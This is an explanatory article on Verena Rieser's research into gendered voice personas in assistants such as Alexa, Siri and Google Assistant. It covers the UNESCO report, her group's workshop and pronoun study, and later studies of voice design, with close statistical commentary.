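# Verena Rieser on gender and voice personas in conversational assistants

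## Why the gender of voice assistants became a research question

Verena Rieser is a computer scientist who works on conversational assistants, software such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant that answers spoken or typed requests in ordinary language. Her work on gender examines how users perceive the female voices and characters that companies gave these products, and whether regularly ordering a female voice about could reinforce stereotypes of women. She did most of this work with colleagues, especially Amanda Cercas Curry, who was her doctoral student, and Gavin Abercrombie, a researcher in her laboratory.

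Rieser took her doctorate at Saarland University in 2008 and became a full professor at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh in 2017. According to Heriot-Watt's *Verena Rieser*, she led the only British team to reach the final of the Alexa Prize, which it did twice. In this Amazon competition, university teams try out their chatbots on the company's American customers, some of whom abused the Heriot-Watt bot. She also co-founded Alana, a conversational AI company. In April 2023 she joined Google DeepMind, where Scottish AI's *Verena Rieser* lists her as a Senior Staff Research Scientist. Her team there works on including the views of different groups in language models. In *Whose Gold?*, a talk at Heriot-Watt, Rieser (2025) discussed the problem that people whose feedback trains an AI system disagree about what is good or safe. Google makes one of the assistants she had studied, but her main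 studies of gender in assistants date from 2020 and 2021, before she joined the company.

### The UNESCO report of 2019

The question reached a wide public on 22 May 2019 with the release of *I'd Blush if I Could*, a report from EQUALS, an international partnership that promotes gender balance in the technology sector. West, Kraut and Chew (2019) wrote it on behalf of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Much of the report concerns the gap in digital skills between men and women, and only the last of its three parts deals with voice assistants.

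The title, "I'd blush if I could", is how Siri used to reply when a user told it "you're a bitch". By April 2019 Apple had changed the reply to "I don't know how to respond to that". West and colleagues considered this flatter but no less submissive, since Siri still did not object to the insult.

They focused on four products that together held over 90 per cent of the market in many countries. All four launched with only a female voice. The replies in the last column come from a 2017 test by the news site Quartz.

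| Assistant | Released | Male voice added | Reply to "You're a bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri (Apple) | October 2011 | June 2013 | "I'd blush if I could" |
| Cortana (Microsoft) | April 2014 | None by 2019 | "Well, that's not going to get us anywhere" |
| Alexa (Amazon) | November 2014 | None by 2019 | "Well, thanks for the feedback" |
| Google Assistant | November 2016 | October 2017 | "My apologies, I don't understand" |

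Voice assistants usually had a female voice by default, even when a male voice was available, and the setting to change it was deep in a menu. EQUALS researchers looked at 70 voice assistants, including lesser-known ones, and found that more than two-thirds had only female voices, though they did not weight the count by number of users. When Quartz tested replies to sexual remarks, Siri told the user to stop only after hearing the same remark eight times in a row. After the Quartz test and a petition with about 17,000 signatures, Apple and Amazon removed their assistants' playful answers to gender insults.

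West and colleagues argued from these facts that assistants shape how people see women. Users give blunt orders and a woman's voice complies, so every exchange pairs "woman" with "assistant". Calvin Lai, a Harvard researcher on unconscious bias, holds that the associations people adopt depend on how often they are exposed to them. With assistants in hundreds of millions of homes and pockets, people would meet this pairing so often that they would come to expect real women to behave like assistants, and would penalise women who did not. Hearing a woman's voice respond passively to insults would likewise suggest to users that women tolerate them.

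The early steps of this argument are well documented, but the last one was a prediction. West and colleagues supported it with Lai's general theory, the opinions of other scholars and the worries of parents whose children had learnt to bark orders at a speaker. They offered no experiment in which using a female assistant changed how anyone treated a woman. They also cited a survey, which they called small, in which about one respondent in a hundred named Siri or Alexa when asked for a female leader in technology. Only 8.3 per cent of respondents thought they could name such a leader, half of those gave a name, and a quarter of that half named an assistant.

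UNESCO was less careful in public. Saniye Gülser Corat, its director for gender equality, stated as fact in UN News' *Are robots sexist?* that the assistants' "hardwired subservience influences how people speak to female voices".

The report ended with eighteen recommendations. Companies should stop making assistants female by default and ask users to choose a voice at set-up. They should test whether customers would accept a "machine gender" that is neither obviously male nor obviously female, and have assistants answer sexual requests with a flat "no". Several other recommendations covered training and promoting women in technology, because West and colleagues traced the female personas largely to male-dominated teams, while conceding that hiring more women would not guarantee a better product. The second recommendation is the important one for Rieser's later work. In it, UNESCO called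 for evidence that its own argument lacked, namely research into how far the gender of assistants affects what men and women do online and offline.

### The defence from market research

Companies had already explained their choice of voices to the press. According to *Conversational Assistants and Gender Stereotypes* (Cercas Curry, Robertson and Rieser, 2020), they cited market research which found that listeners consider female voices more cooperative and helpful, and male voices more trustworthy. Companies therefore give helpers women's voices and tend to choose men's voices for products that have to sound authoritative. An Amazon representative said the company's own research had found women's voices more sympathetic and pleasant, which means customers are more likely to use the device and buy things through it. Apple and Google declined to comment when the UNESCO report appeared, according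 to *Virtual assistants reinforce gender bias, UN finds*, a news story reposted by ISPR.

West and colleagues doubted that people universally prefer female voices. They cited studies in which most people preferred low, masculine voices, voices of the opposite sex, or male voices for authoritative statements and female voices for help. Apple's settings also fit poorly with a universal preference. In 2019 Siri was female by default in 17 of 21 languages, but male in Arabic, British English, Dutch and French. Differences in taste between countries could explain these defaults, but the reason would then be local custom rather than female voices simply sounding better.

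In *Inclusive Conversational AI*, an essay for general readers, Curry and Rieser (2020) granted that customers may well prefer female assistants, but asked how far this preference only reflects an existing social bias. They illustrated the point with an image search for "personal assistant", which returned mostly pictures of attractive women. Someone who has grown up with that picture will find a female assistant natural and say so in a survey, and the company will then build another one. Curry and Rieser also noted that a preference for helpful-sounding office assistants does not explain why many chatbots made for entertainment or companionship have female personas too, including most winners of the Loebner Prize, a contest for human-like chatbots.

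The objection is hard to prove from preference data alone. Listeners might choose a female voice because they like its sound or because they associate women with service, and a survey that records only the choice does not show which. Showing that a preference is biased also does not settle what a company should do about it, since firms routinely cater to customers' tastes without asking where they came from. The objection therefore depends on whether catering to this taste harms anyone, a question on which UNESCO lacked evidence.

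### Bias from data and bias from design

Most research on bias in language technology deals with bias that programs learn from data. For example, programs can represent a word as a list of numbers, called a word embedding, based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. If the text links men with engineering and women with housework, the embeddings will too. Researchers have found similar effects in machine translation and in software that works out whom a pronoun refers to. Cercas Curry and colleagues distinguished this from the bias they studied, which enters when people design the product.

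James Giangola, a lead designer of Google Assistant's personality, told *The Atlantic* that the team had imagined the assistant as a young woman from Colorado, the youngest daughter of a research librarian and a physics professor, who had won $100,000 on a children's quiz show and enjoyed kayaking. The team invented these details rather than taking them from training data, just as people at Amazon chose the name Alexa.

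Learnt biases and design decisions need different remedies. To reduce a learnt bias, engineers have to detect it in a model's behaviour and then change the data or correct the model, often with incomplete success. A design decision has identifiable authors, who can reverse it. West and colleagues had not separated the two. Their essay blamed sexist training data ("bias in, bias out") but also described professional writers scripting the assistants' jokes.

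The border is not always sharp, however, as the idea of a persona shows. A persona is the character that an assistant presents. In the definition that Cercas Curry and colleagues used, it combines elements of identity (such as age, gender and background facts) with language behaviour and interaction style. Designers usually choose the identity deliberately, but a system can pick up its language and style from data. An assistant with a neutral name and no stated gender could therefore still acquire a way of talking that users associate with women.

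In *Alexa, Google, Siri*, Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2021) used *anthropomorphism* for the human-like behaviour and attributes that designers build into a system, and *personification* for the human qualities that users project onto it. Other authors define the words differently. Microsoft's writers anthropomorphised Cortana by giving it make-believe feelings, likes and dislikes. A customer who thanks a chatbot, knowing that it is a machine, is personifying it. Companies control anthropomorphism but can only influence personification, so a company can declare its assistant genderless while its customers go on calling it "she". Abercrombie and colleagues set out to measure this mismatch by counting pronouns.

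The concern is representational harm, the harm done to a group by the way others portray it. Cercas Curry and colleagues argued that young, submissive female personas can cause it by reinforcing negative stereotypes of women. With a refused loan or a lost job, one can identify a victim and measure the loss. Any damage from portraying women as servants would instead build up gradually across a whole population, which makes the claim both plausible and hard to test.

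### The project to test the claim

Rieser's group took up the problem in a Heriot-Watt University project, *Designing Conversational Assistants to Reduce Gender Bias*, which ran from 2020 to 2023 under grant EP/T023767/1 from the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). Cercas Curry and colleagues wrote that the project aimed to "unpack and verify" some of UNESCO's statements. The team planned to run psychological studies of how an assistant's gender, expressed through voice, content and style, influences people's behaviour online and offline, much as UNESCO's second recommendation had proposed. They would then use the results to develop a method for designing personas less likely to perpetuate bias, with tools that people without programming skills could use.

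The project combined conversational AI, the study of social stereotyping, and digital education. Rieser led the work at Heriot-Watt. At the University of Edinburgh, Judy Robertson and Valentina Andries studied how children understand smart speakers and prepared teaching materials. Benedict Jones and Victor Shiramizu at the University of Strathclyde studied how people judge artificial voices.

In UKRI's *Designing conversational assistants to reduce gender bias*, an article about the project, the Strathclyde team reported that some 700 participants judged assistants' voices mainly on how trustworthy and how aggressive they sounded. Pitch strongly predicted how aggressive a voice sounded, and lowering it even slightly made the voice sound markedly more aggressive. People may therefore like female voices partly for their higher pitch, which would give the companies a better defence than the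 one they had used. It would not fully answer Rieser's objection, because listeners may have learnt to hear aggression in low voices from what they expect of men. The participants also rated only how the voices sounded, and the team was just beginning to test whether pitch affects how people treat an assistant.

Nesta, a British innovation foundation, also funded Rieser and Cercas Curry through its "AI for Good" programme in Scotland. This award paid for more practical work: involving the public in design, detecting abusive speech, and building assistants that answer it firmly. The partners included two speech technology companies, the organisation Equate Scotland and Rieser's own company, Alana.

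The two grants fit together a little awkwardly, because one was meant to find out whether female personas do harm, while the other already assumed there was a problem to fix. Even the title of the EPSRC project included the aim to "reduce" a bias whose effects the team had yet to establish. The team acknowledged in the UKRI article that little was known about how to measure or anticipate the harm. Much of the later work was on abuse detection and the safety of chatbots in general. None of the sixteen publications that Heriot-Watt University lists for the project has a title indicating a study of whether talking to a female assistant changes how people treat women. As a more modest first step, the team asked members of the public what kind of assistant they would like.

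## The 2020 workshop on the assistant people would like

In 2020, Cercas Curry, Robertson and Rieser ran an online workshop with the Royal Society of Edinburgh, Scotland's national academy, where they asked members of the public what kind of assistant they would like. The companies' market research had compared female voices with male ones, but people at the workshop could also ask for a voice that was neither.

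Cercas Curry and colleagues chose participatory design, in which members of the public help to shape a product before anyone builds it. Gendered Innovations, a Stanford University project on sex and gender in research, also recommends participatory methods to designers of virtual assistants. Researchers who want opinions about chatbots often use crowdsourcing instead, paying anonymous online workers small sums for short tasks. Crowdsourcing is quick and can bring in hundreds of answers. Workshops usually attract few people, and those who come tend to care about the subject already, but they can hear what the problem is, argue about it and suggest things the researchers had not thought of.

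### What the participants asked for

The workshop took place over two days and combined talks on gendered technology with a questionnaire and a drawing exercise. Of the 128 people who registered, 72 attended, and 34 answered the multiple-choice questions about their ideal assistant. Women made up 72 per cent of respondents to a questionnaire before the event.

The last column of this table shows how far each percentage could be off through chance alone, if the 34 had been a random sample of the public.

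| Preferred voice | People | Share of 34 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic | 11 | 32.4% | 19% to 49% |
| Gender-neutral | 9 | 26.5% | 15% to 43% |
| Female | 7 | 20.6% | 10% to 37% |
| Male | 4 | 11.8% | 5% to 27% |

These four answers account for 31 of the 34 people. Twenty of the 34, or 59 per cent, wanted a robotic or gender-neutral voice, and eleven wanted a male or female one. The four big assistants in the UNESCO report had offered either a female voice alone or a choice between female and male.

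The respondents also leaned towards a human-like character, which seems at odds with wanting a robotic voice. The two preferences may have come from different people, since totals for separate questions do not show how each person answered both. They are also compatible. C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, has a slightly metallic voice and a fussy, anxious, very human personality. Audiences also call C-3PO "he", which points to a weakness in the question about voices. Respondents had to pick from a single list that mixed how mechanical a voice sounds with how male or female it sounds. Someone who ticked "robotic" might have wanted to avoid a gendered voice, or might just have wanted the machine to sound like a machine.

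The organisers invited participants to draw the body they imagined for Alexa. This gave them more freedom than the questionnaire, because they could express ideas that a multiple-choice list might leave out. The paper reproduces four selected drawings, which cannot show how common any idea was. Alexa is also a woman's name, which may have led some people to draw a woman and others to deliberately avoid drawing one. The team used drawing again at the Edinburgh International Science Festival in 2022, this time with children, according to Heriot-Watt University.

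For comparison, Cercas Curry and colleagues looked at existing chatbots and assistants and found that 71 per cent were female by default and 36 per cent were human-like. The paper gives the number of systems as 14 but lists only 13. The percentages fit a total of 14, with ten female systems and five human-like ones. If the total were 13, the female share would be between 69 and 77 per cent, so the discrepancy hardly matters. The result is also close to the earlier EQUALS count.

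About 71 per cent of the systems were female, but only 21 per cent of respondents wanted a female voice. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since even the top of the range for respondents wanting a female voice is 37 per cent. However, the first figure counts products, regardless of how many people use them, while the second counts people at a particular event.

### How much weight 34 answers can bear

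We can infer very little from the ranking of the four options. Eleven people chose a robotic voice and seven chose a female one, so the two would have tied if two people had switched from robotic to female. If both voices were equally popular among the public, a split at least this uneven would turn up in about half of all samples of eighteen people choosing between them.

When the answers are grouped, twenty people chose a robotic or gender-neutral voice and eleven chose a male or female one. This is weak evidence of a preference, because a split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven. There is stronger evidence that people did not agree on a single voice. No voice won a majority, and the upper end of the uncertainty range for the most popular one is just under half.

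All these calculations assume a random sample, which the workshop did not have, because people chose to attend and knew what it was about. *READY, FIRE, AIM*, a humour column in the Pagosa Daily Post (2020), quoted the announcement of the webinar, dated 25 August 2020. The webinar was to cover the "frequent personification as an obedient female" of Alexa and Siri, and their failure to respond constructively to abuse. Anyone who liked Alexa's voice and saw no problem with it had little reason to sign up. Fewer than half of those who attended answered the questions, and they may have been the most interested.

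The talks could have shifted the answers further, because the team collected them during and after the event. Someone who has just heard that female assistants may reinforce sexism will probably hesitate to ask for one, either because the talk changed their mind or because they guess what the organisers hope to hear. A researcher could measure this effect by asking people the same question before and after the talks, or by comparing them with a similar group who had heard none. A bigger audience would narrow the ranges in the table but would not remove the bias.

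This is a common difficulty when one event both informs the public and measures its opinion. The talks helped with participatory design, because people can make better suggestions once they understand the issue, but they made the event less reliable as an opinion poll. The team continued the public discussion in 2021 with a science festival event. Its speakers included Mark West, lead author of the UNESCO report, and Fiona Linton-Forrest of a BBC design team, according to the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *Edinburgh Science Festival Event*.

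The workshop is best read as a source of ideas. It showed that some people, when asked, wanted voices that were not on the market, but not how many people wanted them.

### Letting users configure the assistant

Cercas Curry and colleagues found no clear consensus, so they suggested that "one possible solution" was to let people configure or personalise their assistants. The Heriot-Watt project already planned tools for this. According to its website, letting non-experts set a persona's features should also allow a wider critical discussion.

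Letting users configure the assistant makes good sense as an answer to differing tastes. If a third of people want a robot and a fifth want a woman, any single voice will disappoint most of them. But the concern in the UNESCO report was stereotypes, and a user can be happy with an assistant that reinforces them. *Hey Google, Do You Have a Personality?* (Pradhan and Lazar, 2021), a review of how designers create personas, lists meeting users' needs and reinforcing social stereotypes as separate open questions. Configuration directly addresses users' needs, but whether it helps with stereotypes depends on what people choose.

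Rieser's objection to the companies' market research also applies here. If customers' tastes already reflect a bias, a menu of voices lets them act on it, and a fully configurable persona would let someone build a more submissive female persona than any company would be willing to sell. One can fairly reply that adults may set up their own devices as they like, but someone who defends choice this way is no longer claiming that it reduces stereotyping.

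An assistant uses its default voice unless the user picks another. UNESCO's argument rests on how often people hear a woman's voice taking orders, so the number of people who use each voice matters, rather than the number of voices on the menu. Suppose that 90 per cent of users keep a female default and the others split evenly between male and female voices. Then 95 per cent of users hear a woman, and adding twenty more voices would not change that unless more people opened the menu. The person who sets up a speaker also chooses the voice for everyone else in the room, including children and guests.

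A new voice does not free an assistant from stereotypes either. In a study described by National Geographic, people booked a flight or took a financial survey with the help of voices of different pitches. They immediately assigned each voice a gender and were more likely to call the female-sounding ones "delicate" and "empathetic". Switching to a male voice may therefore replace one set of assumptions with another. Several of the workshop's respondents wanted a gender-neutral voice to avoid this, but that only works if listeners hear it as neutral.

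Letting users choose a voice still helps somewhat to counter stereotyping. People who dislike the female voice can switch, and companies have to develop alternatives, which they need before they can change a default. Choice would help far more if companies also stopped preselecting a voice.

### Siri without a default voice

Fortune (2021) reported on 1 April that Apple would require new users to pick one of four voices when they set up Siri. For American English, two of these were male and two female, according to The Conversation. At the time, Alexa still had only a female voice, and Google named its assistant's voices after colours, according to GearBrain's *Apple’s Siri voice assistant is no longer female by default (or male)*.

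Apple released the change to the public on 26 April in iOS 14.5, a new version of the iPhone's operating system. Apple (2021) announced that Siri "no longer has a default voice" and presented the change as part of its commitment to diversity and inclusion. UNESCO had recommended something similar two years earlier. The change dealt with the problem of inertia for new users, who had to choose a voice during set-up, but it had less effect on existing owners, who could keep the voice they had.

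Apple's announcement contained no figures on which voices people chose. If most Americans picked a female voice without a default, that would support the companies' account of customer taste, though the taste might still come from a stereotype. An even split would suggest that female voices had dominated earlier because they were the default. Apple could learn more about this from the choices people make during set-up than any workshop could.

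The article in The Conversation questioned how meaningful the change was. It cited the sociologists Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy, who argue that companies developed voice assistants to do "wifework", the domestic duties that traditionally fell to wives. On this view the voice is only part of the problem, because Siri still does chores like keeping the shopping list when it has a man's voice. This could also be progress, since users would hear a man doing the chores, but neither reading has much evidence.

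### What Siri and Alexa offer in 2026

Siri's menu has since grown. On 8 June, Apple (2026) introduced a rebuilt version, Siri AI, with more expressive voices on its newest devices. Users can adjust the pace of these voices and their expressivity, meaning the amount of emotion and emphasis. A test version in August offered these controls for seven American and four British voices, according to MacRumors' *Latest iOS 27 Beta Expands Siri AI Voice Customization* (2026). Each control has five levels, as Mayo (2026) reported in *The new iOS 27 beta further expands Siri voice customization options*, which makes 275 combinations of voice, pace and expressivity. In the released version, the controls are still limited to American and British voices, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*.

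Users can now get fairly close to what most workshop respondents wanted but did not get in 2020. Moving Siri's expressivity control to the left makes it sound "more robotic and neutral", according to Engadget's *How to change Siri's voice*. "Neutral" here refers to emotion, so a flatter female voice may still sound female. The robotic voice is also plainly not the product's selling point. Hill (2026) titled a guide to the new Siri *The robot voice is gone* and promised to make it sound "truly human".

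Amazon went further than Apple by letting users change the assistant's character as well as its voice. Its rebuilt assistant, Alexa+, has eight voices, four masculine and four feminine, according to Tom's Guide's *Alexa+ now lets you customize its personality*. In February 2026 Amazon added four personality styles, Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy. It built each style from five features: expressiveness, emotional openness, formality, directness and humour. The styles resemble the adjustable persona that the Heriot-Watt team had in mind, except that Amazon sets the features and users choose among the four styles.

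Alexa+ still has a default voice, and it is female. An ArcaMax columnist described it as faster and perkier than the original and said it was apparently called "Feminine 1, upbeat". Most of the people the columnist had talked to wanted the old voice back. Amazon still offers an enhanced version of that voice as "Feminine 2, relaxed", according to its help page *Personalize Alexa's Voice Responses*. This is an anecdote, but it suggests another reason to be cautious about preferences. People may like a voice because they are used to it, and for most Alexa owners that voice was a woman's.

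Android Authority reported that all four personality styles use the same core voice unless the user changes it. Someone who selects Sweet and keeps the default voice therefore hears a warm, encouraging female voice, which the reviewer thought sounded almost "a little flirtatious" in a sample. Sassy comes much closer to the assertive assistant that critics had asked for, but it is unavailable when Amazon's children's mode is on. Users have to change the style and voice separately on each device.

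On 4 December 2026 Amazon introduced another voice in Germany and Austria, which it labels "feminin, kraftvoll" (feminine, powerful), according to mobiFlip's *Amazon spendiert Alexa+ eine neue Stimme* (2026). A powerful woman is at least a different character from the one UNESCO criticised. Amazon's wording about the product has changed less. Although it offers four masculine voices, it still promises on its page about the personality styles that the styles will not alter "her capabilities".

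## The 2021 study of pronouns and of what assistants say about themselves

By 2021, Amazon, Apple and Google all presented their assistants as genderless. Abercrombie, Cercas Curry, Mugdha Pandya and Rieser compared this claim with the pronouns customers use for the assistants and with the assistants' own replies. They published the results in August 2021 at a workshop on gender bias in language technology.

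### The companies' claims

Amazon wrote in its branding guidelines that Alexa "isn't a person, but she has a persona". It used "she" even though it described this persona as an AI without a body or a gender identity. Apple told developers not to use words like "she" or "him" for Siri. Google advised developers not to gender the services they built for its assistant, though it accepted that users would probably project human features onto a neutral design.

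The team also put the question to the assistants, on 20 April 2021.

| Assistant | "Are you human?" | "What's your gender?" |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa | "I like to imagine myself a bit like an aurora borealis" | "As an AI, I don't have a gender" |
| Google Assistant | "I've been told I'm personable" | "I don't have a gender" |
| Siri | "I'm not a person or a robot, I'm software, here to help" | "I am gender-less, like cacti and certain species of fish" |

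All three replies deny a gender, but only Siri's is direct about whether it is human. The design of the products also fits poorly with these denials. Siri is a Scandinavian woman's name and Alexa is a common woman's name, although Amazon says it named Alexa after the library of Alexandria. Only Google chose a name that isn't also a person's name.

### Counting "she" and "it"

To find out how customers see the assistants, the team collected 39,123 English-language reviews and posts in March 2021 from Amazon, Google Play and the Reddit forums devoted to each assistant. A program called a co-reference resolver then worked out which pronouns referred to the assistant. For example, in "I asked Alexa to play jazz and she did", it should link "she" to Alexa. The team took "she", "he" and singular "they" as signs that the writer was personifying the assistant, and "it" as a sign that the writer was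 not.

| Assistant and source | Texts | she/her | he/him | they/them | it | Pronouns (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa, Amazon reviews | 5,000 | 70.1% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 26.8% | 194 |
| Alexa, Google Play | 12,537 | 76.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% | 20.4% | 886 |
| Alexa, Reddit | 5,022 | 74.7% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 19.9% | 834 |
| Google Assistant, Google Play | 13,144 | 36.8% | 6.2% | 3.3% | 55.4% | 242 |
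| Google Assistant, Reddit | 2,064 | 11.2% | 3.6% | 4.7% | 80.5% | 169 |
| Siri, Reddit | 1,356 | 81.2% | 6.1% | 3.1% | 10.7% | 197 |

The last column is not in the paper. It estimates each row's total as the smallest number that would produce all the row's percentages, which the paper gives to two decimal places. By this estimate, the 39,123 texts contained only about 2,500 relevant pronouns. That is still enough to establish the main result, because the gap between Google Assistant and the other two assistants is far too large to be chance. Reddit is the only source that covers all three assistants, and the gap is widest there.

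The percentages are shares of pronouns, although Abercrombie and colleagues wrote of the share of "users" who call Alexa "her". A reviewer who writes "she" six times is therefore counted six times, while one who writes only "Alexa" is left out. Many users may be left out this way. Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022), in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants*, cite a study by Fortunati and colleagues in which half the participants talked about Alexa without gendered language and one in five explicitly labelled Alexa neutral or different. It is safer to conclude that people who use a pronoun for Alexa usually choose "she" than that three-quarters of users think of Alexa as female.

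The team also wrote that people used gendered pronouns for Google Assistant just under half the time. This is true on Google Play, where "she" and "he" together make up 43 per cent, but on Reddit they make up only 15 per cent.

Almost nobody called Alexa "he", and Alexa had no male voice at the time. Google Assistant and Siri both offered one, and "he" made up about 4 to 6 per cent of the pronouns people used for them. The voice people hear therefore probably has some influence on the pronoun they use, but the team did not know how many users had chosen a male voice.

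As a second measure of personification, the team scored the Reddit posts for emotional language with LIWC, a program that counts words in categories such as positive emotion. Posts about Alexa scored 60 for emotional tone, those about Google Assistant 55 and those about Siri 42. By this measure people personified Siri least, yet Siri had the highest share of "she". The two measures evidently capture different things. Someone can call Siri "she" because it has a woman's name, without feeling attached to it.

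### How human the replies were

For the second part of the study, the researchers drew 300 questions at random from PersonaChat, a collection of conversations in which people play an assigned character. They kept 100 that made sense on their own, such as "Do you have kids?" and "What is your favorite color?", and put them to each assistant. Two doctoral researchers then marked a reply as human-like if it displayed sentience or claimed to do something only humans do.

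They marked 47 per cent of Google Assistant's replies as human-like, 22 per cent of Alexa's and 12 per cent of Siri's. One of Google's replies was "I'm stuck inside a device! Help! Just kidding, I like it in here".

Since such judgements are subjective, the team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

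A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If both annotators mark 27 per cent of replies as human-like, which was the overall rate, they will agree on about 61 per cent of replies by chance. The overall kappa was 0.67, so they must have agreed on about 87 per cent. They found Alexa's replies easiest to judge (0.76) and had more trouble with Siri's (0.58) and Google's (0.55). By the same arithmetic, they disagreed on roughly 22 of Google's 100 replies and 9 of Siri's, which is a lot for Siri given that only 12 of its replies counted as human-like.

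Much of the difference between the assistants comes from how often they answered. Siri gave no answer to 63 of the questions, Alexa to 43 and Google Assistant to only 8. If none of these non-answers counted as human-like, the human-like shares of the remaining answers are about 51 per cent for Google Assistant (47 of 92), 39 per cent for Alexa (22 of 57) and 32 per cent for Siri (12 of 37). Google Assistant's share is then about one and a half times Siri's, compared with about four times when non-answers are included.

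### Weak signs of gendered language

The team then tested whether the replies sounded like a woman's, using two methods. The first relied on word embeddings. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers, written cos(o, a), which is higher when the words appear in similar contexts. For the set O of distinct words in an assistant's replies and a set A of gendered words, the team averaged over all pairs:

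cos(O, A) = mean of cos(o, a) for every o in O and every a in A

They calculated this once with a list F of female words ("she", "mother", "aunt") and once with a list M of male words ("he", "father", "uncle"). They measured the lean towards female language as cos(O, F) − cos(O, M), which was 0.0040 for Alexa, 0.0098 for Google Assistant and 0.0016 for Siri. These differences are tiny, given that the similarity between the two word lists was 0.32.

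The method is unlikely to produce a much larger result because it averages over all the distinct words an assistant uses. If an assistant uses 200 distinct words, five of them are strongly feminine, each leaning female by 0.2, and the rest are neutral, the average is only 0.005, about the size of the team's results. The researchers acknowledged that their data contained few words that could suggest a gender. The word lists are also slightly uneven, because the female list includes "sexy" and the male list has no counterpart.

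For the second method they used LIWC again, comparing the replies with the lines of male and female film characters across 90 categories of words. All three assistants were marginally closer to the women, by 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The categories that best separated the two comparisons were mostly pronouns, including "I". But anyone who answers "Do you have kids?" is likely to say "I", so the questions may have made the replies more like the women's lines. In the five categories that separated them best, 14 of the assistants' 15 scores were also nearer the men's score than the women's. This can happen because the overall measure compares the shape of the whole profile instead of the individual scores, but it shows that the result is weak evidence.

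### Whether the replies cause the gendering

Abercrombie and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the assistants' outputs are ambiguous about being human, and that users personify and gender them "as a result". Their data do not support this. Google Assistant gave the most human-like replies, but people mostly called it "it". Siri gave the fewest and had the highest share of "she" among the pronouns people used for it. Ranking the three assistants by human-like replies gives the reverse of ranking them by share of "she", but with only three systems this would happen by chance one time in six, so it does not show that human-like replies discourage "she".

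Many reviewers had probably never heard these replies. The questions came from small talk between people, and someone who uses Alexa for timers and music has little reason to ask about its family. Some of the Alexa reviews also date from 2017, four years before the team recorded the replies.

The authors were more careful in their discussion. They attributed the gendering "at least partly" to aspects of the design, and suggested that people call Google Assistant "it" because of its name. This fits the data better, but the three products also differ in their voices, their customers and the websites that supplied the texts. A neutral name alone may not stop people from assigning a gender, either. Ashley Martin, a researcher at Stanford Graduate School of Business, found that people assumed an object called "Miuu" was a "he" or a "she". To separate the causes, researchers would need to randomly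 assign people to different versions of one assistant. Eight versions would be enough to test two names, two voices and two styles of reply.

### What the authors advised

Abercrombie and colleagues suggested that designers consider making assistants in servile roles male by default. They cited Beeb, an assistant the BBC was developing in 2019, as a rare example. They reasoned that listeners would hear even a neutral voice as gendered, and that female assistants attract abuse. A male default would directly break the link between women and service that worried UNESCO. It would also put men in the servile role, but this is less likely to reinforce a stereotype, since few people think of men as naturally suited to secretarial work.

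Later research suggests that a male default may also have drawbacks. According to Trinity College Dublin's *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it*, participants in an experiment exploited AI agents labelled female more than they exploited humans labelled female, and distrusted AI agents labelled male more than they distrusted humans labelled male. However, the experiment used labels rather than voices.

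The authors also saw merit in Siri's practical, evasive style, which might avoid some ethical problems but be less engaging. They recognised that companies want engagement. The case for plain replies is weaker if it rests on gender, because people still called Siri "she" despite its plain style.

Finally, they advised that companies which design human-like, gendered personas "should not claim the opposite". This advice holds whatever causes the gendering, because a company only has to describe its own choices accurately to follow it. "I don't have a gender" is true of software, but it leaves out that Amazon gave Alexa a woman's name and voice.

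### Voices that are neither male nor female

The team's doubts about neutral voices came from Selina Jeanne Sutton. In 2019, the year of the UNESCO report, a project released Q, a synthetic voice it billed as the first genderless one. In *Gender Ambiguous, not Genderless* (2020), Sutton warned that the timing made Q look like the solution to UNESCO's problem. Sutton argued that listeners assign gender to a voice, which has none of its own, and that they also draw on everything else about an assistant, such as its name and tasks. A genderless voice is pointless if these other features suggest a woman. Sutton therefore proposed calling voices like Q "gender ambiguous".

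Researchers have since tested how listeners hear these voices. Mooshammer and Etzrodt adjusted the pitch and resonance of a synthetic German voice to make a male, a female and an ambiguous version. They named the voice Kim and had it state a fact about aeroplanes, love or penguins to 343 people, 113 of whom heard the ambiguous version. In *Nonbinary Voices for Digital Assistants* (2024), Längle, Schlögl and colleagues had 161 people listen to a nonbinary voice that offered them a product. The figures for Q come from its producers.

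| Voice | Listeners | Ambiguous or nonbinary | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 4,500 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Kim (Mooshammer and Etzrodt) | 113 | 20% | 46% | 34% |
| Nonbinary voice (Längle and colleagues) | 161 | 25% | 65% | 10% |

Half or more of the listeners heard a gender each time, as Sutton predicted, but they were not very sure of it. Only about a quarter of Kim's listeners chose "male" or "female" outright, compared with about 90 per cent of those who heard the clearly male or female versions. The rest of Kim's listeners who leaned one way chose "rather male" or "rather female".

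The evidence on context is mixed. The topic Kim talked about had no significant effect on the gender people heard. People who thought of the topic as feminine heard a more female voice, but the same listeners gave both ratings, so either could have influenced the other. Pictures may matter more. A researcher's post, *New study! How visuals shape the way we perceive voice assistant gender* (2025), reports that listeners tended to hear Quinn, Apple's ambiguous Siri voice, as female, especially when it was paired with a woman's portrait.

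Ambiguous voices can still be useful despite Sutton's point. UNESCO worried about millions of people hearing a woman take orders. If a third of listeners hear Kim as a woman and nearly half hear a man, the public no longer gets one consistent message, even if few individuals hear a neutral voice. An ambiguous voice can also weaken gendering. *Hearing Ambiguity* (De Cet, Seaborn and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people who heard one were less likely to give a gender to the robots they sketched.

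It is less clear whether people like these voices. De Cet, Obaid and Torre (2025), in *Breaking the Binary*, reviewed 36 studies and found mixed reactions. Only five defined the kind of voice they used, which makes the studies hard to compare. In *Hearing Ambiguity*, 222 people, with equal numbers of men, women and nonbinary people, rated six such voices. Nonbinary listeners trusted the voices less and disliked them more than the other listeners did. An ambiguous voice may therefore help counter stereotypes without appealing to the nonbinary people it is meant to represent.

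### From gender to human-like cues in general

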